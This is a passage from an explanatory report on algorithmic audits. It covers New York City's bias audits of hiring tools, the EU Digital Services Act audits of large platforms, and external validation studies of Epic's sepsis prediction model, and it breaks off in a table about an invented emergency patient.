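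The audit consists of a few calculations. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates the selection rate, the share of applicants that the tool moved forward. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains that if a tool only gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and then calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who scored above the median. The employer publishes these rates with the number of applicants in each group and the number whose sex or race is unknown. The auditor may leave a group out of the comparison if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but has to justify this.

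#### The impact ratio

The main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's rate ÷ the rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool moves 50 men and 40 women forward. The men's selection rate is 0.5 and the women's is 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

American employers pay attention to that number because of the four-fifths rule, under which federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The women in the example are exactly at 0.8, and one fewer success would put them below it. The rule is a rule of thumb, so neither a low ratio nor a high one settles whether there was illegal discrimination. With groups of 100, a gap of ten or more people would arise by chance about one time in six even if the tool treated both sexes alike. The rule's federal standing has also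 become less certain. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcement based on unequal outcomes contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, at 0.8 or any other value. Under this law, an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing that figure and may keep using the tool.

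The audit also doesn't cover age or disability. Nor does it measure whether the tool picks good employees, so a tool that scored applicants at random would probably get excellent impact ratios.

### How few employers publish

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits from 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 of the employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted the notice for applicants. The law could most clearly apply to the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time. Of these, 14 (about 5%) had posted a report and 12 had posted the notice.

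The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool doesn't "substantially assist" anyone, or might have chosen not to publish its audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell these cases apart. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about, for example, warehouse work.

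The audits that employers published looked good. The 18 reports included 13 distinct ones, which contained 386 impact ratios. Only nine of the ratios, about 2%, were below 0.8, although the paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which doesn't match its count. Auditors had told the researchers' colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

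Keeping a bad result private can cost an employer less than publishing it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a much larger discrimination case. The polluting plants in Gujarat needed a lenient auditor to hide a bad reading, but an employer in New York can hire an honest auditor and not publish the report. Better auditors would not fix this, because the law creates the incentive.

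### What the published audits report

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to find every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. Some employers had also replaced the previous year's report at the same web address. The researchers found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool as used for one type of job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

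These audits reported less favorable results than the earlier batch. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with the 2% that Wright and colleagues found, because a report may contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

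The auditors also calculated the ratios differently. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition because each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate. Most of these auditors seem to have differed over which groups to include when finding the highest rate. Leaving out a small group that had the highest rate changes every other group's ratio.

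Basic facts were often missing too. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool in 86% of the audits, although the law requires it. They couldn't identify the job in 62%, though the law doesn't require its disclosure. Readers of those audits can learn whether a tool treated groups equally, but not which job it was choosing people for.

### The auditors' account

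Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other people working under the law (an early draft of *Auditing Work* counted 16). They had different ideas of what an auditor does, and the researchers sorted them into four roles, some of which overlap:

- Some prepare a client for an audit, for instance by helping it to collect and organise data.
- Some do the calculations and write the report.
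- Some also advise the client on how to reduce any bias they find.
- Some certify that someone else has done the audit properly.

Preparing clients for audits was often better business than auditing them, because an audit happens only once a year. Two interviewees refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor shouldn't give advice. Others saw no conflict, and one said that working closely with clients on their data improved the audit. That may well be true, but accounting firms made the same argument for selling consulting to audit clients. A few employers went further and had another of their own departments do the audit, reasoning that it was independent enough.

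The auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed had backgrounds that included social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology, so some of them knew a good deal about hiring. Groves and colleagues didn't compare the quality of their audits. The study doesn't include the large management consultancies, because they weren't doing audits under this law at the time. The three most common auditors in Gerchick and colleagues' collection were Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI. The evidence from New York therefore can't show whether large consultancies understand their clients' work.

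#### Getting data from vendors

The employer has to get the audit, but the vendor often holds the data. One auditor described the vendor as "our only adversarial or third party" and had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what they needed for the audit. Others ran into confidentiality agreements between the vendor and the employer. Some clients shared little data at first and handed over the rest only after early results suggested a problem.

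An auditor who does get the data has to decide which parts to use, and the city gives little guidance. One auditor told the researchers that a dishonest one could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Outsiders would be unlikely to notice, since the published summary doesn't include the rows.

Some employers had never recorded applicants' race or sex, and a few argued that their tools therefore couldn't be biased. The rules forbid auditors to guess these details, but interviewees said that guessing still happens, usually based on applicants' names, which are a poor guide to race in a city as diverse as New York. One client with no data on sex assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female. An audit that used this assumption would rest partly on made-up data.

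Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggested that an auditor who has enough of a model's answers can measure a fairness gap reasonably well from those alone. The auditors in New York often had plenty of answers but didn't know which group each applicant belonged to.

### Missing, pooled and invented data

In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. In several audits, far more applicants had missing details than known ones. The required calculations leave these people out, which can change the result completely.

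Suppose an audit includes 100 men, of whom the tool moved 50 forward, and 100 women, of whom it moved 45 forward. The women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9, above the 0.8 threshold. The audit leaves out another 60 applicants who didn't state their sex. Of these, 40 were women, of whom 10 moved forward, and 20 were men, of whom 12 did. Including them brings the totals to 55 of 140 women (39%) and 62 of 120 men (52%), and the women's ratio falls to 0.76. With different numbers, including the missing applicants could have shown that women did better than men.

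An auditor who can't find out who the 60 were can still calculate how much they might matter. Gerchick and colleagues assume that all the applicants with missing details belong to one group, and that the tool either rejected or selected every one of them:

selected ÷ (applicants + missing) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)

For the women in the example, the lower limit is 45 ÷ 160, or 28%, and the upper limit is 105 ÷ 160, or 66%. Dividing by the men's 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.56 and 1.31. The researchers applied this method to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the method's assumption about the missing applicants is extreme. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Many of the reassuring ratios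 are therefore less certain than they look, although neither figure shows that a tool is biased.

Knowing how people apply for the job could help here. Applicants may skip the question about race because it comes at the end of a long form, or because they fear the answer will count against them. Those who skip it out of fear could differ a good deal from the people who answer. An auditor who has filled in the form would at least know where the question is, although this would not recover the missing answers.

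#### Other employers' applicants

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can publish such an audit only if it contributed some of its own data or has never used the tool, according to the National Law Review. The audit can therefore contain very little data from the employer that publishes it.

For example, ten employers might each use the same tool to assess 100 men and 100 women. At each of the first nine, the tool moves 50 men and 50 women forward, but at the tenth it moves 50 men and 20 women forward. In the combined data, 500 of 1,000 men and 470 of 1,000 women move forward, an impact ratio of 0.94. The tenth employer can post this figure, although its own ratio is 0.4.

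Gerchick and colleagues found that several employers' reports had many identical results. Reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, seemed likely to be based on the same analyses. The law may allow this, but applicants couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer they were applying to.

If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used records of real applicants, and the rest were unclear about which they used. Some of the test data was very poor. In at least one audit, the scores for imaginary applicants came from a random-number function, so the audit tested little besides that function. Another audit relied entirely on test data, and its dashboard of green, yellow and red ratings showed green for every result.

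### How recruiters use the score

Even with complete, real data from the right employer, an audit can measure the wrong thing. Auditors of scoring tools have to report who scores above the median, but employers choose their own cut-offs, and a popular employer may interview only the top tenth of applicants.

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Three employers could use the same scores in different ways:

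| Who moves forward | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone above the median, as in the audit | 520 | 480 | 0.92 |
| The top tenth | 120 | 80 | 0.67 |
| Everyone except the bottom fifth | 804 | 796 | 0.99 |

These numbers could arise if the men's scores were about 10% more spread out than the women's and slightly higher on average. The small difference at the median then becomes a large one near the top. The audit's figure of 0.92 is correct, but it misleads anyone who applies to the employer that interviews only the top tenth.

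An auditor could find the real cut-off by asking recruiters how far down the list they read. The law allows auditors to add results for that cut-off, and at least one published report gave results for several. But an auditor who does only what the law requires will report results at the median, even if they know the recruiters' habits well. The problem lies partly in the law and partly in what auditors know about the work, and fixing only one might not be enough. If the law required results at the real cut-off, someone would still have to find out what it was, especially if recruiters read until they had enough people to interview.

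Knowledge of the workplace matters even more in deciding whether the law applies. Groves and colleagues point out that "assisting" describes how people and organisations make hiring decisions, not a property of the software. One employer may therefore need an audit while another that bought the same tool does not.

An employer's written policy might treat the tool's score as one of five equally important factors, which would put the tool outside the law. But if a recruiter with 400 applications and one free afternoon sorts them by score and reads only the first 30, the other 370 applicants are rejected because of the score alone. The tool has then replaced human judgement for most applicants, and the employer should have had it audited.

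Someone could discover this by watching the recruiter or checking which applications anyone had opened. But the employer usually decides whether the law applies before it hires an auditor, and the people who decide, often managers and lawyers, may know only the written policy. If they wrongly conclude that the law does not apply, no auditor will be there to correct them, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.

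### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city agency had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The agency had examined 32 companies with published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. They write for DCI, which sells these audits and could gain from stricter enforcement.

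The 17 problems were only potential violations. All 32 companies had published something, so the review can't show how many employers that published nothing should have done so.

The city agency relied mainly on complaints, but complaining was difficult. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, three quarters of the complaints never reached the agency. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are complying, especially since few applicants would know that a tool had rejected them.

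Lack of expertise explains part of the agency's poor results. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the agency acknowledged its limited technical ability but didn't consistently ask the city's technology office for help, even in deciding whether a tool was covered. The agency also didn't use its own enforcement workbook. Some of the 17 problems probably called for more careful checking rather than more expertise, because a reviewer can notice badly posted results or an auditor who may not be independent without understanding machine learning.

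The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult the technology office, check whether companies renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools when it investigates. It declined to study why so few people complain, to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

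The interviews could be the most useful of these changes if the agency talks to recruiters as well as managers. A demonstration is likely to cover the software's features, but it won't show what a recruiter does with 400 applications.

The audit rules seem to have stayed the same in 2026, though the New York City Council passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Enforcement may become stricter. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the agency to be more aggressive across all its work under Commissioner Sam Levine, who has more money and staff than before.

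### What the law has achieved

Most of the auditors interviewed liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly. One defended it as "the first pancake", which is always awful but has to come before the better ones. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) also presents the law as the first of its kind in the country, passed when no broad national legislation existed.

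The law has changed what some employers do. One auditor said the audits got clients to gather information about a system in one document and gave staff words for discussing it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure their results and consider whether they need the tools at all.

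They also point out that nobody knows whether applicants are better off when an employer gives up its tool. Employers don't have to publish impact ratios for human recruiters. An applicant who sees that a tool has a ratio of 0.75 might reasonably ask to be assessed by a person instead and face a worse bias that nobody has measured.

The strongest argument for the law is that it let outsiders find its faults. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise 116 audits because employers had to publish the number of applicants with missing details, and the Comptroller's staff could recheck the agency's work because they had the same public reports. Connecticut has borrowed parts of New York's approach for a law that takes effect in October 2027. That law requires employers to notify applicants about their tools but not to publish bias audits, so researchers there will have much less to check.

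## Accounting firms' audits of large online platforms in the European Union

Audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on how online services handle illegal and harmful material, are much broader than New York's bias audits. Large accounting and consulting firms do most of these audits, which cover companies such as Meta, TikTok and Google. The auditors examine, among other things, recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts, videos or products each user sees. Platforms published the first reports in late 2024, and some of the third round had not been published by the start of December 2026.

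### What the law asks of the auditor

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers dozens of obligations, from publishing readable terms to assessing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. For each obligation, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must recommend changes unless the conclusion is "positive". The platform then has a month to set out how it will make those changes or why it won't.

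The independence rules resemble those for financial auditors. A firm may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to in the 12 months after it. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. The platform still chooses the auditor. Article 37 requires auditors to have "proven expertise in the area of risk management, technical competence and capabilities", but doesn't mention content moderation, the work of deciding which posts stay up.

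The European Commission requires a "reasonable" level of assurance in a delegated regulation that fills in the details of the Digital Services Act. To accountants, this means high but not absolute confidence. Accountants also offer limited assurance, for which they do less work and typically report only that they noticed nothing wrong. The audit firm Forvis Mazars asked for limited assurance in the first year because platforms and auditors didn't yet have a common understanding of the criteria. The Commission instead wanted rigour "from the very start", but left the methods flexible so that good practice could develop.

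According to Deloitte, the final rules base the audit criteria on the platform's own benchmarks, as platforms and audit firms had requested. An auditor can therefore be reasonably sure that a platform met a standard that the platform itself wrote.

### Who audits whom, and with what results

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat; KPMG audited TikTok; and Deloitte audited LinkedIn, according to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, 2025). X, formerly Twitter, hired the consultancy FTI. Of the 19 services audited, only X and the marketplace AliExpress changed auditors for the second round.

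KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the fullest count of the audit results, covering 23 services in the second round. KPMG sells these audits, so it benefits if they appear effective.

| Conclusions on individual obligations | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

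The overall opinions look much worse, because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative opinion. If an audit covered 60 obligations and each had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, only about one platform in 40 would avoid a negative opinion. A negative conclusion can also concern a fault that the platform has already corrected. The Google Play audit that Google (2025) published has a separate category for such conclusions.

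The table's percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. These made up between 17% and 20% of the total at Facebook, Instagram and the retailer Zalando. Zalando's auditors didn't have enough evidence, while the auditors of Facebook and Instagram mostly declined to give a conclusion because the Commission was investigating.

Results also differed by subject. For the duty to assess systemic risks, 32% of conclusions in 2025 were positive, 45% were positive with comments and 5% were negative, and auditors reached no conclusion in the other 18%. No platform got a negative conclusion on recommender systems in 2025, compared with 13% to 25% the year before, depending on the obligation. KPMG calls the overall trend a steady improvement. The platforms may have improved, but the percentages would look the same if they had only learned which documents satisfy an auditor.

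### How one auditor tested a recommender system

In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), BDO, X's second auditor, lists the steps it took for each obligation, with many names of staff and documents blacked out. The report covers August 2024 to June 2025. BDO and X agreed the terms of the audit on 26 March 2025, so the auditors probably observed little of the first seven months directly.

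Four of the obligations concern the recommender system, and BDO gave a positive conclusion on all of them:

| What X must do | What BDO did |
|---|---|
| Explain the main parameters of its recommender systems in plain language | Asked staff, read the terms of service and the page they link to, and judged the language plain |
| Say which criteria matter most, and why | Asked staff and checked that X's public documentation included this |
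| Let users change their preferred option easily | Asked staff, read the documentation, and found the "For You" and "Following" tabs on the live site |
| Offer an option that doesn't use profiling | Asked staff and inspected two items whose names are blacked out |

The auditors verified that X had published an explanation, but they could not have determined from the visible steps whether it was true. The auditors mention no code or test accounts in these four entries, although the blacked-out items could include some.

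TikTok tells users why it recommends a video, but these explanations can be wrong. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which accounts that had never commented on anything were told "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos TikTok showed them. An auditor who read only TikTok's documentation would not have noticed these false explanations.

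#### Did anyone know content moderation?

BDO's team consisted of accountants and certified information systems auditors, including people who knew data science and privacy law. BDO's description of the team doesn't mention anyone who had moderated content. Someone on the team may have done so, but BDO evidently didn't consider it a qualification worth listing.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. X reported that no such case had arisen during the ten-month audit period, so BDO examined only the design of the process. A former moderator would probably have asked how a network with tens of millions of European users could go ten months without a case. There may be an innocent explanation, such as that X suspends these users under its own rules and doesn't count them under the Act, but the answer would affect what the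 auditor should test next.

BDO counted 75 requirements. It gave no opinion on 10 and checked only the design of X's processes for another 14. Its conclusions on the remaining 51 were positive or positive with comments.

BDO also had to decide whether X had hired an independent and competent auditor, which meant judging itself. Its conclusion was positive, based partly on a document in which X confirmed BDO's expertise.

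### Auditing a risk assessment

Most auditors in the first round treated the assessment of systemic risks as a question of procedure. According to Albert, who reviewed all 19 reports, they checked whether the platform had a documented process, had matched each risk with a countermeasure, and had paperwork that broadly fitted the Act. A platform must, for instance, assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact". The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but didn't say whether any particular feature should have been assessed, which would have meant deciding what counts as critical. These audits fit Michael Power's description of auditors who check the system of control instead of the work.

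FTI went further in its audit of X, reporting that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X told the auditors that it had a separate assessment of data risks but never gave it to them. FTI also questioned a policy called "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had listed the policy only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI pointed out that leaving the posts up could also create risk and expected X to consider both.

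This last criticism is about how a policy affects the posts people see, and making it required some understanding of moderation. The other criticisms were mostly about missing paperwork. FTI was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on managing systemic risk.

X declined to follow the recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law, and then replaced FTI with BDO. The Act allows platforms to change auditors, and financial auditors in the EU generally have to rotate. But a platform that can replace a critical auditor has the same power over its auditor as the polluting plants in Gujarat had over theirs, and other audit firms will have noticed that X replaced FTI.

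### Why auditors stay silent during investigations

BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group says auditors should often give no conclusion on an obligation while the Commission is investigating the platform over it, because the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. BDO gave a similar reason for giving no conclusion on 10 obligations, including those on assessing and reducing systemic risk.

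Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Albert cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the Act permits this silence. The Commission had not formally addressed the question when Albert wrote in December 2025.

The firms' argument is a weak reason to give no conclusion, because auditors never see all the evidence that exists and an opinion covers only what they examined. FTI gave a conclusion during the same investigation. Auditors also disagree on how a missing conclusion affects the overall opinion. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because conclusions were missing, although it had reached no negative conclusion on any single obligation, while the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

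### What critics would change

Before the first audit reports came out, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, expected traditional audit firms to dominate the work and standardise it. They warned that ambitious research methods could be lost because of subcontracting, tight timetables and the firms' other business. Traditional firms did dominate the work, and the first auditors also used ISAE 3000, an accounting standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements.

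Solarova and colleagues list the techniques that standard allows: inspecting records, observing a process, questioning people, getting confirmation from third parties, and repeating a procedure independently. They object that accountants developed these techniques for fairly static systems. A control on invoices that works today will probably work tomorrow, but a recommender system responds differently to each user. In the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, they found that auditors had tested the same obligations inconsistently and without much technical depth. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined reports on 19 services and also found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' transparency.

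Solarova and colleagues propose simulating users and recording what the algorithm shows them. On X, for example, an auditor could create two accounts that follow the same people, then spend a week clicking on posts about football with one and posts about politics with the other. If the "Following" tab doesn't use profiling, both accounts should see the same posts there. The auditor would have to plan the test carefully, since research cited in the paper found that small choices, such as how long each session lasts, can change the result.

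#### Sampling the posts themselves

In *Doing Audits Right?*, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) recommend that auditors draw samples of posts suited to each risk and have people judge them against the law and the platform's terms. Under the delegated regulation, auditors are already expected to justify their sample sizes and sampling methods.

A sample drawn before moderation contains what users upload, while one drawn afterwards contains what other users see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people upload a million posts, of which 10,000 are illegal. The platform removes 8,000 of the illegal posts and, by mistake, 4,000 legal ones. Of the 988,000 posts left, 2,000 are illegal, or about 0.2%. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about two of them, too few to estimate that share reliably. It would contain none of the legal posts removed by mistake, so the auditor couldn't discover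 that a third of the removals were wrong. To find that out, the auditor would need a sample from before moderation or from the removed posts.

The people judging the sample would also need to know the relevant language, local law and politics. Even then, Sekwenz and colleagues warn that perfect ground truth is usually unattainable, partly because people disagree about what breaks the rules. Judging a sample is still better than reading the moderation policy, because an auditor could find mistakes that the platform doesn't know about.

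In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children, which serve as an outside benchmark. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies in the latest round compared their own measures with the guidelines. Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and send people to less safe sites. FTI, its auditor, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Auditors can evidently reach a blunt conclusion on a disputed question, although this one hasn't changed what Pornhub does.

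### Auditors' opinions against the Commission's findings

The Commission has now reached its own findings on several platforms, so it should be possible to check whether the auditors had noticed the same problems.

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, in what eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* describes as the first decision of its kind under the Act. One ground was that X's blue checkmark misled users about which accounts were verified (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The others were an advertising archive that lacked essential data and poor access to public data for researchers.

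The Commission's findings on Meta and TikTok are preliminary. In October 2025 it found that both gave researchers inadequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It has since objected to features such as infinite scroll on both companies' platforms, as Matheson's *EU Commission finds platform's 'addictive design' breaches DSA* reports for TikTok. It also found that Meta hadn't adequately assessed the risks (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

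| The Commission's finding | What auditors had concluded |
|---|---|
| X: checkmark, advertising archive and researchers' access (final) | BDO gave no opinion on any of the three in 2025 |
| Facebook and Instagram: addictive design and its risks (preliminary) | EY gave no opinion on the assessment or reduction of systemic risks in 2024 |
| TikTok: addictive design (preliminary) | KPMG gave no opinion on the same duties in 2024 |
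| Facebook, Instagram and TikTok: researchers' access (preliminary) | No auditor of any platform reached a negative conclusion on data access in 2025 |

The comparison is a poor test of the auditors' accuracy, because they mostly gave no answer. They follow the industry's guidance, which leads them to give no answer in the cases where someone could later check their work against the regulator's. The last row comes closest to a disagreement between auditor and regulator, but KPMG notes that investigations and limited testing constrained those conclusions too.

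The Commission didn't need special powers to make some of its findings. datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10* quotes a preliminary finding that anyone can easily find children's private TikTok accounts through other users' lists of followers, which an auditor could have checked with a phone. The Commission had also published its preliminary reasons on all three of X's breaches in July 2024, before BDO's audit period began, so BDO knew what to look for.

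An audit could be sound even if it gave a positive conclusion and the Commission then found a breach. The auditor and the Commission may have examined different periods, and a platform can fix a fault or introduce one in between. BDO's audit of X covered ten months, while the Commission had been investigating the company since December 2023. They may also interpret the law differently. BDO acknowledged in its report that different but acceptable benchmarks can produce materially different results, and the Commission isn't bound by the ones X chose. The Commission can also demand information from the company and gather evidence elsewhere, whereas the auditor depends mainly on what the client provides.

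The Commission could also be wrong. A Meta spokesperson told The Hill that the company denied breaching the Act, and said its reporting options, appeals process and data access tools met the law's requirements. Courts may eventually have to decide who is right.

A fairer test would compare the conclusions auditors reached before the Commission opened an investigation with the Commission's findings on the same obligation and period. But it would show only the breaches auditors missed on platforms the Commission chose to investigate. To learn how often auditors raise false alarms, someone would also have to re-examine a random sample of obligations, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

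## Studies of medical AI tools in daily clinical work

Medicine has the best records of AI tools that did well in one test and badly in another. A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient fell ill, so researchers can compare a tool's predictions with what happened, which nobody could do in the invented claims office. The best-known studies examined tools in use between 2018 and 2020. Their findings about those products are out of date, but they still show how a test can mislead, and studies published in 2026 repeated the most important one on a newer version of the tool.

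Few of these studies were formal audits, but many of the researchers worked at hospitals that used the tool, so they were independent of the vendor and could ask a colleague how the work was done. That combination was rare in the audit methods that Davis and colleagues reviewed.

### The first outside test of Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs, such as a fever and a fast heartbeat, are common to many other conditions. Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that reads each patient's record every 15 to 20 minutes and scores the risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

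*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

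With an alert at any score of 6 or more, which was within Epic's recommended range, the stays divided like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis prediction model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and still raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. If staff reassessed patients every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would assess 109 patients for each case they found, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

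Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the sepsis patients the model missed. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an early warning is supposed to help, but it issued alerts on about 38 hospital stays for each of them.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic calculated its figure by identifying sepsis from billing codes and dating its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms. An auditor who checked Epic's claim using Epic's definition would therefore have confirmed it, and a hospital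 that relied on the audit would have bought a tool that mostly identified sepsis that its doctors had already recognised.

### Data created after doctors suspect sepsis

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and treatment, and those orders go into the same record the model uses. The original model's inputs included antibiotics. A model can therefore look accurate because it detects that a doctor already suspects sepsis. This problem is called label leakage.

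Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital from October 2018 to December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them. The researchers calculated the model's results three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
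|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign that staff suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs that staff suspected sepsis were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (which looks for bacteria) or a lactate test (which can show that organs are short of oxygen). In 84.8% of sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. So for most patients, the model did no better than chance during the only period when a warning could have given staff new information.

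Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop. Any model has less data early in a stay, and the median record contained 22 orders at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. To measure this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model without doctors' orders, using information such as vital signs and past visits. Its AUC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. A rough guess is that more than half of the drop in Epic's model came from predicting earlier with less data. The cause matters for repairing the model, but it doesn't make the current version more useful to a hospital that has already installed it.

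#### Two invented patients

The following patient arrives at an emergency department where an alert appears at a score of 6.

| Time | Event | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The patient arrives with a fever | 3 |
| 14:45 | A nurse writes a low blood pressure reading on paper and tells the doctor that the patient seems confused | 3 |
| 15:00 | The doctor orders a lactate test and blood cultures | 4 |
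| 15:20 | The doctor orders antibiotics | 5 |
| 15:40 | The alert appears | 9 |
| 16:05 | Test results come back, and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis | 12 |
| 16:30 | The nurse types in the blood pressure reading and dates it 14:45 | 14 |

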